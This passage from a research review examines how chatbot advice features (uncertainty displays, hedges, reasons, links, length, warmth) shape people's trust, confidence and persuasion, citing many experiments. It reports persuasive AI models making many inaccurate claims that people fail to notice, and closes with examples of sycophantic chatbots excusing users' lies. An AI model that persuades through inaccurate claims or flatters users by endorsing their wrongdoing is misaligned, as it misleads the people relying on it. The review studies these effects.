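A chatbot can also show its uncertainty beside the text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 people, who answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, which the researchers call relation-level uncertainty. The third saw token-level uncertainty, with a darker red background behind words the model had given a lower probability. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

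Marking individual words raised people's agreement with the AI to 73.0%, from 67.4% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose by about 6 points both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed. The other two displays did not detectably change agreement, and none of the three improved accuracy.

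One possible explanation is that a few words in red make the rest of the answer look verified. The probability a model gives a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may give "physician" a low probability because "doctor" would have fitted equally well, and may give every word of a common myth a high probability.

The diagram had a different effect. People who saw it were less confident in their own answers, but they also checked less. They clicked on the AI's links for only 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and they searched the web less too. Some apparently treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. The three displays differed in appearance, level of detail and how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

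These results suggest that showing doubt may not always make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 400 people worked on logic problems and numerical estimates with a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or answers that only implied the conclusion. According to the paper, warnings changed people's awareness more readily than their behavior, and making advice harder to use could change how much people relied on it without helping them tell good advice from bad.

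### Wrong answers that leave people more confident

Advice can also change how sure people are of their own answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had picked along with the questions because it nearly always got them wrong. (Stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly.)

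In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a later experiment that displayed the AI's answer automatically and offered no reward for accuracy, they declined 35% of the time without AI and 1% with it. Across the experiments without such rewards, people were correct 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, the advice must have led some of them to get questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it.

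One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, the average rating was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. People who declined to answer and then rated their confidence at 0 could explain only a small part of this gap. Declined questions made up 17% of responses in the group without AI, so even if all of them were rated 0, the average for the remaining responses would be about 36.

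When people earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less often and their accuracy with it rose from 10% to 17%. People with the same incentive and no AI were still much more accurate, at 33%.

Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people had access to an answer, not how sure the answer sounded, so the rise in confidence could come from having any answer at all. Repeating the experiment with firm and hedged versions of the same wrong answers would be useful. The closest evidence here comes from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, where people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, though the difference was small (about 5.9 compared with 5.6 on a seven-point scale).

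Access to AI does not always raise confidence. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an assistant that had been helping people answer questions about videos began to give wrong answers without warning. Accuracy fell to about 20% on questions for which people had not watched the relevant part, but their confidence hardly changed. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more confidence in themselves than people who received none. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people could decline the advice, and those who did gained more confidence than those who took it. These results suggest only that people don't reliably become less confident when an AI misleads them.

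### When a hedge is worth its cost

One objection to hedging is that the runner may ignore correct advice because it came with "I'm not sure". A simple example shows when hedging is still worthwhile.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people one answer each, and 70 of the answers are right. It states them all firmly, and 90% of people act on them. Then 63 people act on right advice and 27 on errors. Now suppose the chatbot hedges 40 answers, including 24 of the 30 errors, and only 50% of people act on a hedged answer. The number of people acting on errors falls to 17.4 (6 × 0.9 + 24 × 0.5), and the number acting on right advice falls to 56.6 (54 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.5). The table compares this with hedging 40 answers at random and with hedging all of them.

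| Hedging | People acting on right advice | People acting on errors | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 27.0 | 0 |
| 40 answers, including 24 errors | 56.6 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| 40 answers at random | 51.8 | 22.2 | 0 |
| All answers | 35.0 | 15.0 | 0 |

Well-placed hedges stop 9.6 people from acting on wrong advice and 6.4 from acting on right advice. This is worthwhile if acting on wrong advice does more than two-thirds as much harm as acting on right advice does good. Random hedges stop only 4.8 people from acting on wrong advice and 11.2 from acting on right advice, so they are worthwhile only if the harm is more than 2.3 times the good.

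More generally, let b be the benefit of acting on right advice and c the harm of acting on wrong advice. If a hedge lowers uptake equally for right and wrong answers, hedging a group of answers helps when:

wrong answers in the group × c > right answers in the group × b

This condition does not depend on how much hedging reduces uptake. A weaker hedge would stop fewer people from acting on errors and lead fewer people to ignore good advice, in the same proportion. That matters because a drop from 90% to 50% is larger than most of the effects in this section. If hedged uptake were 65%, the well-placed hedges would stop 6 people from acting on errors and lead 4 to ignore good advice.

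The usual reply to the objection is that hedges help when they mark wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) offers direct evidence. When the researchers hedged all the wrong messages and no others, acceptance of wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right messages did not change statistically significantly (79% to 74%). In practice, though, nobody knows in advance which messages are wrong. When the AI hedged based on its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged messages were right, and the hedges made people think those messages were less likely to be correct.

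Randomly placed hedges improved participants' accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which complicates this reply. In the example above, people who don't act on an answer do nothing, but those participants could look things up. If the runner responds to a hedge by seeing a physiotherapist, even a hedge on correct advice may lead to little worse than an unnecessary appointment. Such a hedge does much more harm when there is no time to check. A chatbot may be unable to tell whether someone's chest pain is a heart attack but have good grounds for saying that they should call an ambulance. It should then hedge the diagnosis and state the recommendation firmly.

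Hedging every answer is unlikely to work for long. The last row of the table assumes that people keep taking hedges seriously, but they may start to ignore a phrase that appears on every answer, much as the bilingual speakers discounted hedges in Japanese. Hedges have to be selective to be useful, and the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured suggest that models have some of the information needed to hedge selectively. Liu and colleagues improved faithfulness by up to 61% without retraining, by prompting models to reflect on their own confidence.

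Developers may still hesitate to use such methods. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges were more accurate than people who saw none, but less willing to use the system in future (2.91 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale).

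## Specific steps, reasons and sources

A man who sleeps badly asks a chatbot what to do, and it recommends that he drink less coffee. He might want a more specific answer, which could mean at least four things. The table shows the recommendation with each one added.

| Addition | Advice |
|---|---|
| Concrete steps | "Drink less coffee. Have your last cup with lunch, and keep decaf at your desk for the afternoon." |
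| A precise figure | "Drink less coffee. You should fall asleep 17 minutes sooner." |
| A reason | "Drink less coffee. Caffeine blocks a chemical that makes you sleepy, and it stays in your body for hours." |
| Sources | "Drink less coffee," followed by links to two medical pages about insomnia |

(The 17 minutes is an invented figure, though nothing in the sentence gives that away.)

Specific steps may help a user act on advice once they have decided to follow it. A precise figure may make the advice sound more certain, a reason may change the user's mind, and a link lets them check the claim if they open it. Chatbots often combine these features, so a study that compares "specific" with "vague" answers can't establish which one mattered.

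### Concrete steps

People tend to like practical answers. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that crowd workers often trusted the worse of two answers more when it was clearer or more actionable, but the study measured only trust, not whether people acted on the answers. In the UK trial, telling the chatbot to give concrete advice did not detectably make people more likely to follow its advice, although they reported following advice more often when more of the chatbot's messages contained advice.

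These results concern different properties of the advice, because the grader that Luettgau and colleagues used counted "You might want to try meditation" the same as a detailed weekly plan.

The instruction also raised the share of messages containing advice by only 2 points. That share was about 5 points higher among people who followed the advice than among people who didn't. Suppose, generously, that this whole association was causal. Each extra point of advice density (the share of messages with advice) would then raise follow-through by roughly:

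gap in density × p × (1 − p) / variance of density

Here p is the share of people who followed the advice. If density had a standard deviation of 10 points across conversations, the result is 0.05 × 0.756 × 0.244 / 0.01 = 0.92, so the instruction would have raised follow-through by about 1.8 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the increase would have been about half a point. The trial probably would not have detected either effect.

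The association may arise because motivated people ask for more suggestions, but it also has an arithmetic explanation. Someone who receives several suggestions can truthfully report following the advice after acting on only one. If each suggestion independently has a 40% chance of being followed, however many are given, then 40% of people who receive one suggestion will follow it, and 78% of people who receive three will follow at least one (1 − 0.6³).

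Steps can also fail because people can't carry them out. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) asked 114 people whose partners had used technology to monitor or harass them to rate how actionable chatbots' answers were. Some found the answers too long or too hard to follow. Others mentioned cost, technical difficulties, or the danger that the abuse would escalate. Experts who reviewed the answers found some concrete but useless steps, such as using a VPN (which hides internet traffic) against spyware on a phone. The survivors only rated the answers, so we don't know how many would have tried the steps.

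A better experiment would hold the recommendation constant. The chatbot would first choose one suggestion for each person, such as seeing a doctor about a sore back. The researchers would then randomly assign people to receive the suggestion alone, with steps for booking the appointment, or with filler text as long as the steps. They would separately randomize whether the chatbot added two unrelated suggestions, to separate the effect of more advice from the effect of more concrete advice. They would track only whether people followed the original suggestion, ideally through a record such as a booking confirmation. If about 75% of people followed the suggestion without steps, the researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point improvement.

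### Precise figures

Precision is a reasonable sign of knowledge in people. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. Precision also gave information about people's confidence that their explicit ratings of it did not.

Listeners seem to judge speakers partly by how precise their numbers are. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes experiments by Oppenheimer, Angulo and Jerez-Fernandez in which participants judged people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who said "2,600 miles". In a paid game, 163 people guessed the prices of items and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had suggested figures like $63 over those who had suggested ones like $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right.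 No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could exploit this preference, since it depends on how confident advisers seem and not on what they know.

According to Zhang and Schwarz (2013), people rely more on precise figures unless they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. *Context, precision, and social perception* also found, in two experiments, that the impression a precise number creates depends on the setting.

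All of these experiments concerned human speakers, and their results may not carry over to language models. No published experiment seems to vary the precision of a language model's figures. A person who says "2,611 miles" has probably looked it up, while a language model can produce an exact figure as easily as a round one. Users might ignore the precision if they know this, or give it too much credit if they don't. Researchers could test this cheaply by having a chatbot recommend an estimate of either 160 or 163 and comparing the weight of advice. This would also measure how far people follow an adviser, whereas the price game measured which adviser they chose.

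### Reasons in moral advice

The clearest experiments on whether giving reasons makes people more likely to follow advice concern moral questions. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analyzed the judgments of 1,269 people who read advice about this dilemma and then decided whether pushing the stranger was right. The advice came from two answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022, one in favor of sacrificing one person to save five and one against. Some participants saw the full answer and others saw only its recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table gives the percentage who thought it right to push the stranger.

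| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78 | 19 | 59 |

The last column measures influence because each person saw a randomly chosen recommendation. The advice had a large influence in every row, and adding an argument did not increase it. Averaged over the two advisers, the argument changed influence by about −6.5 points, with a rough 95% interval from −16 to 3. This is fairly good evidence that these particular arguments added little influence. People did find ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument, rating it 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one.

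Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma burdensome, accept any advice that relieves them of it, and then justify the decision to themselves by finding the advice plausible. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* offers some support. When people knew nothing about the adviser, they took more advice on subjective or uncertain matters than on questions with an objectively correct answer.

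Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. In their third study, 663 people marked on a 100-point slider what someone in such a situation should do. They then talked with a chatbot, received its advice to take the selfish option, and used the slider again. The advice came in three versions:

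- Good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for.
- No reasons, only a recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which kept the length similar.
- Absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, while advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Advice with good reasons was not detectably more effective than advice without reasons.

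Reasons made a large difference in the study by Landes and colleagues and none in the study by Krügel and colleagues, because only the first tested bad reasons. In both studies, good reasons added nothing detectable to a bare recommendation, whether the dilemma was about a laptop or about pushing a stranger. Landes and colleagues recorded judgments before and after the advice, while Krügel and colleagues recorded them only afterwards, but since both got this result, the measure doesn't explain the difference between the papers, and neither does the kind of dilemma.

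The results for the laptop and similar dilemmas also make it less likely that people follow unexplained advice only to escape a painful choice, because few people would find a choice over $100 painful. Landes and colleagues propose that people check whether an answer seems good enough and then accept it unless something is obviously wrong.

Their second study fits this account. Before advising 490 people on a dilemma, a chatbot gave them either useful or useless advice on other problems, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless chatbot −33 and the useful one 38. Yet when both chatbots gave the same sensible-looking advice on the dilemma, it influenced people about equally. In their first study, 189 people were also influenced about equally by advice labeled as ChatGPT's and advice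 labeled as a philosopher's. Like the students who followed a chatbot after four errors in a row, people seemed to judge the advice itself more than its source.

There are three problems with concluding that good reasons are useless. The first is statistical uncertainty. The averages that Landes and colleagues report imply that good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 when no reasons were given. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to 7 points, so good reasons may have helped somewhat.

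Another is that participants could easily supply the reasons themselves. Anyone reading about the laptop or the trolley already knows that $300 is more than $200 and that five deaths are worse than one. But the man who sleeps badly may not know how long caffeine stays in his body, so a reason could tell him something new.

The bad reasons were also extremely bad. Most poor advice comes with reasons that are weak, irrelevant or subtly false, and neither paper tested whether people notice such flaws. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that people would move away from the absurd advice, so that result also needs replication.

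Both papers measured what people thought someone should do, without requiring anyone to act on it. The charity experiment by Maier and colleagues involved real money. Donations did not differ detectably between people advised by the chatbot and people advised by humans, although the odds that the adviser justified its recommendation were about ten times as high for the chatbot. The chatbot also named an amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for the humans, but the average amounts named were almost the same (£36.70 and £35.90). The researchers did not randomize whether advisers gave reasons, and the advisers differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that reasons fail to change behavior.

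### Explanations and links in factual answers

On factual questions, people are more likely to adopt an answer that comes with an explanation. In their 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult questions with two options each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. The table shows the percentage of final answers that matched Theta's.

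| Answer included | Uptake of right answers | Uptake of wrong answers | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Explanation only | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Links only | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |

Explanations made people more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers. Averaged over answers with and without links, the increase was about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones. ChatGPT had written fluent explanations for both, and people who didn't know the answer had little else to judge by. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, 65% of people wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was.

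Links were more useful. Without an explanation, they raised uptake of right answers by 6 points and lowered uptake of wrong answers by 10. But links alone aren't always the best choice. Compared with links alone, adding an explanation raised uptake of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, the explanation leads to more correct decisions when:

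6.5 × p > 8.7 × (1 − p)

This holds when the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time, as most chatbots probably are on everyday questions. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a more accurate chatbot answering easier questions, but nobody has tested this here.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and participants opened at least one in only about 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who left the links unopened and 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. They still answered incorrectly in 63% of these cases, although the links led to real pages that were generally accurate.

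Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, average confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so Kim and colleagues could check whether people noticed. The explanation about Brazil, for example, put more than two-thirds of South Americans there but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred on only three of the twelve questions, and the researchers had not placed them at random, so some of the gap may come from the questions themselves.

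As with the absurd reasons about the laptop, a visible flaw put some people off. But about 70% still accepted an answer whose explanation contradicted it, so people can't be relied on to catch errors that are harder to see. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them.

They also warn that their links were better than many that chatbots provide. Other researchers have found that chatbots often cite pages that don't support their claims, and sometimes pages that don't exist. If most people never open a link, a fake one may raise their confidence as much as a real one.

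## Length and amount of information

Adding steps, reasons or sources to an answer also makes it longer. If a man who sleeps badly is convinced by one chatbot's 180-word answer about coffee but not by another's 60-word answer, the longer one may have convinced him because of its length or because it contained more facts. Researchers measure factual content as information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. This count would include "caffeine stays in the body for hours" but not "you deserve a good night's sleep".

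Despite its name, information density is a total, so a conversation twice as long has twice the information density if the kind of text is the same. When researchers compare chatbots with people, speed also differs. A chatbot can produce 180 words almost at once, while a person may need several minutes to type them. Someone waiting for a reply may get bored, but also has time to think of objections.

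Longer replies usually contain more claims, and a faster writer can fit more of both into a conversation. To separate the three, researchers could randomly assign people to different versions of the same advice:

| Version | Words | Claims | Delay before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 3 | None |
| Padded | 180 | 3 | None |
| Packed | 180 | 9 | None |
| Packed and slow | 180 | 9 | 90 seconds |

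Comparing the short and padded versions would show the effect of extra words, comparing the padded and packed versions would show the effect of extra claims, and comparing the last two versions would show the effect of delay. The padding would have to be chosen carefully, because irrelevant text can weaken the relevant points around it. The largest persuasion experiments changed several of these features at once, so they provide less direct evidence about which one matters.

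### The number of claims and persuasion

The biggest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. They used the usual before-and-after design, with ratings from 0 to 100 and conversations averaging nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final ratings between people a model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

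Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy, such as telling stories or presenting a lot of facts and evidence. The basic instruction shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the instruction to present facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6, or 27% more. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points. Two strategies, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

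To measure information density, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o list the checkable claims in every message, and it found 466,769 in about 669,000 messages. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Strategies that led models to make more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99 because the study compared only eight strategies.

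The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so the strategies caused the differences in persuasion, but it is less certain that the claims did. A model told to present evidence may also sound more serious, write more and ask fewer questions. Comparing conversations with written messages has a similar problem. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the model was 41% more persuasive. The conversation let people raise their own objections, but it almost certainly also contained more text and more claims.

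Newer models may make many more claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot given the same persuasion instructions as in the earlier study made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in that study. The 0.70 figure is an average over many models and strategies, including some that produced few facts, so the newer model may explain only part of the difference.

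### Why persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. Overall, 81% of claims met that threshold. But instructing models to provide information lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment. A training method that made open models 2.3 points more persuasive also lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points.

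To see how far persuasion could go, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. The language models made an average of 22.1 claims in each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. A person therefore read roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones in one of the most persuasive conversations, and about 5 and 1 in an average one. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points of additional persuasion.

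The study did not find that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make up information did not detectably change how persuasive it was, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of facts it knows reliably and turn to weaker material. If so, a developer who asks for more evidence in each answer could unintentionally get more errors.

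### Expert humans and an AI slowed to their speed

Human experts are a useful comparison because they know how to argue but can't write as fast as an AI model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged typed messages with a partner without knowing whether it was a human or an AI. In the first three, the partner argued for one of ten UK policy positions. The AI models received the information instruction used in the earlier study.

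All the humans except a group of randomly chosen laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the positions for the experiment and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The table shows how far each group moved people on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

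| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI, see how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

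The same experiment included an AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The table compares it with the ordinary AI and the coached debaters. The debaters' number of claims is estimated from the reported increase after coaching.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Turns | Claims per conversation | Persuasion relative to ordinary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
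| Ordinary AI | 294 | Under 1 | 6.5 | 37 | 0 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | About 4.6 | −4.1 |

Once the AI had to write shorter, slower replies, it had no detectable lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on long, fast replies. Having more turns doesn't explain the advantage, because the constrained AI lost it despite having almost as many turns as the unconstrained AI.

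The experiment can't show whether length, speed or the number of claims mattered most, because the constraint changed all three. The results do count against the idea that making more claims per 100 words makes a model more persuasive, since the ordinary AI was more persuasive with about 1.9 than the constrained AI was with about 3.4.

Other results also suggest that the number of claims affects persuasion. The constraint lowered people's ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7. In an analysis that included both the number of words and the number of claims, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human persuaders and AI models, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in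 persuasion.

The number of claims predicts persuasion well, but it doesn't explain the coached debaters' results as well. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as they did, yet it wasn't more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or gained something from seeming more human.

### Two null results for length

In the UK advice trial (Luettgau et al.), GPT-4o's average message length did not differ detectably between people who later said they had followed its advice and people who said they had not. However, the trial did not randomize length, and people with harder problems may have received longer answers but been less able to act on them, which could hide a benefit of length. Average message length also doesn't measure the total amount of advice each person received.

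In the flood-budget experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that answer length did not predict how much people's confidence in the experts shifted. All the answers made the same arguments, but some were roughly 119 words long rather than 98 because they referred to the person's background and used analogies. This resembles a comparison between the short and padded versions above, except that the padding was personal, which could have had a separate effect.

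The difference in length in the flood experiment was also too small to show much. In the expert experiment, cutting the AI's replies from 294 words to 55 lowered persuasion by 4.2 points. If persuasion rose with the logarithm of length at the same rate, going from 98 words to 119 would add about half a point. The flood experiment couldn't have detected an effect that small, because its 95% interval for the effect of longer answers ran from about −6 to 3 points. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the larger studies. Neither does that of the UK trial, which measured reported action instead of opinion.

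In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers.

### Why a long argument can change a mind but not a habit

Acting on advice takes time and sometimes money, so suggestions compete with one another. Facts don't, because each new one can shift an opinion a little without further effort. Suppose a man who sleeps badly has the energy to make two changes and picks them at random from a chatbot's list. He has a 67% chance of picking the most useful one if the list has three items, and a 17% chance if it has twelve.

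A longer list of suggestions could raise reported uptake while making people less likely to take the most useful step. Studies usually ask whether someone followed the advice, and a person who acted on any one suggestion can truthfully say yes. Nobody has tested this directly with chatbots, but some of the abuse survivors in the study by Prakash and colleagues said the answers were too long to follow.

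*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* provides the best experimental evidence that facts can change opinions without producing as much action as other strategies do. In its second experiment, models used one of eight strategies to persuade people to sign a real petition. Giving facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to increase support for the petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase of the eight. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

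Facts still had a large effect on signing, and the strategies differed by only 7.5 points, so information does lead to action. But it seems to add less than it does for opinions, probably because many people who don't sign already agree with the cause. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, and raised signing mostly among people who already did. Similarly, someone who knows they should drink less coffee may need a plan more than another fact about caffeine.

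The final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows that an AI using facts can also persuade people to give money. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

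The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, which is more relevant to the decision to donate than general facts about poverty. People also rated it well above the canvassers for helping them plan how to act. The experiment didn't test an AI limited to human speed and message length, so we don't know how much of its advantage came from writing more. Donating up to £1 also takes only a moment, while following most advice about health or work takes longer. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

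### Whether more claims inform people or overwhelm them

Extra claims might persuade because they give people good reasons they hadn't known, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one that a particular person finds convincing. But people might instead treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, or receive claims faster than they can check them. The conversations in the first three expert experiments had a median length of 14 minutes. Someone who received 37 claims in that time would have about 23 seconds for each, including the time to write replies.

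People in those experiments didn't seem to notice errors. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. This suggests that people weren't judging each claim carefully, but the volume of claims may not be the reason. Someone who knows little about a policy may be unable to spot a false statistic even when it is the only one.

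The follow-up surveys are some evidence against the idea that the AI persuaded people by overwhelming them. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had persuaded people only by making points faster than they could object, it should have lost a larger share of its effect than the slower humans did. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share as the humans did, although the human estimate is too uncertain for a precise comparison.

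An experiment could test whether claims persuade by informing people or by overwhelming them. Everyone would receive the same twelve claims, but half would have to wait ten minutes before giving their opinion, with the text and a search engine available. If the claims persuade by overwhelming people, the effect should shrink when people have time to check them. If they persuade by informing people, the effect should mostly survive, provided the claims are true. A second test would add facts that people already know. These should add little if claims persuade by informing, but they could still persuade if people respond to the number of arguments.

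The most useful test would vary the number of claims separately for right and wrong recommendations. If extra claims help people judge advice, people should get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because a wrong recommendation has fewer good facts to support it. If extra claims mainly give people too much to check, they should increase acceptance of wrong advice about as much as acceptance of right advice. In the closest existing result, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers by similar amounts. But they compared explanations with none at all, so they did not test whether people accept wrong advice more often when it comes with twelve claims than with three.

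## Warmth, flattery and agreement

A man tells his brother that he can't come to his birthday dinner because he has to work. In fact he is tired and stays at home. The brother finds out, and the man asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong. The chatbot could write in a warm tone (friendly, caring or encouraging), praise him, or agree with what he did. These features often occur together, but a reply can have any one of them without the others:

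| Feature | Reply |
|---|---|
| Warmth | "Oh, that sounds like an exhausting week, and I'm sorry it ended this way. You did let him down, though, and I'd tell him so." |
| Praise | "You describe your own behavior with unusual honesty. The lie was wrong. Apologize to your brother." |
| Agreement | "Tiredness is a legitimate reason to miss a dinner, and the excuse was an attempt to spare his feelings. No apology is necessary." |
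| None of these | "The lie was wrong. Apologize to your brother." |

Agreement can be hard to notice when the tone is flat. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) quotes a chatbot's reply to someone who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. In almost academic wording, the reply excused the deception as "unconventional" but stemming from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

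A chatbot can take a user's side even when it contradicts what they say. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you."

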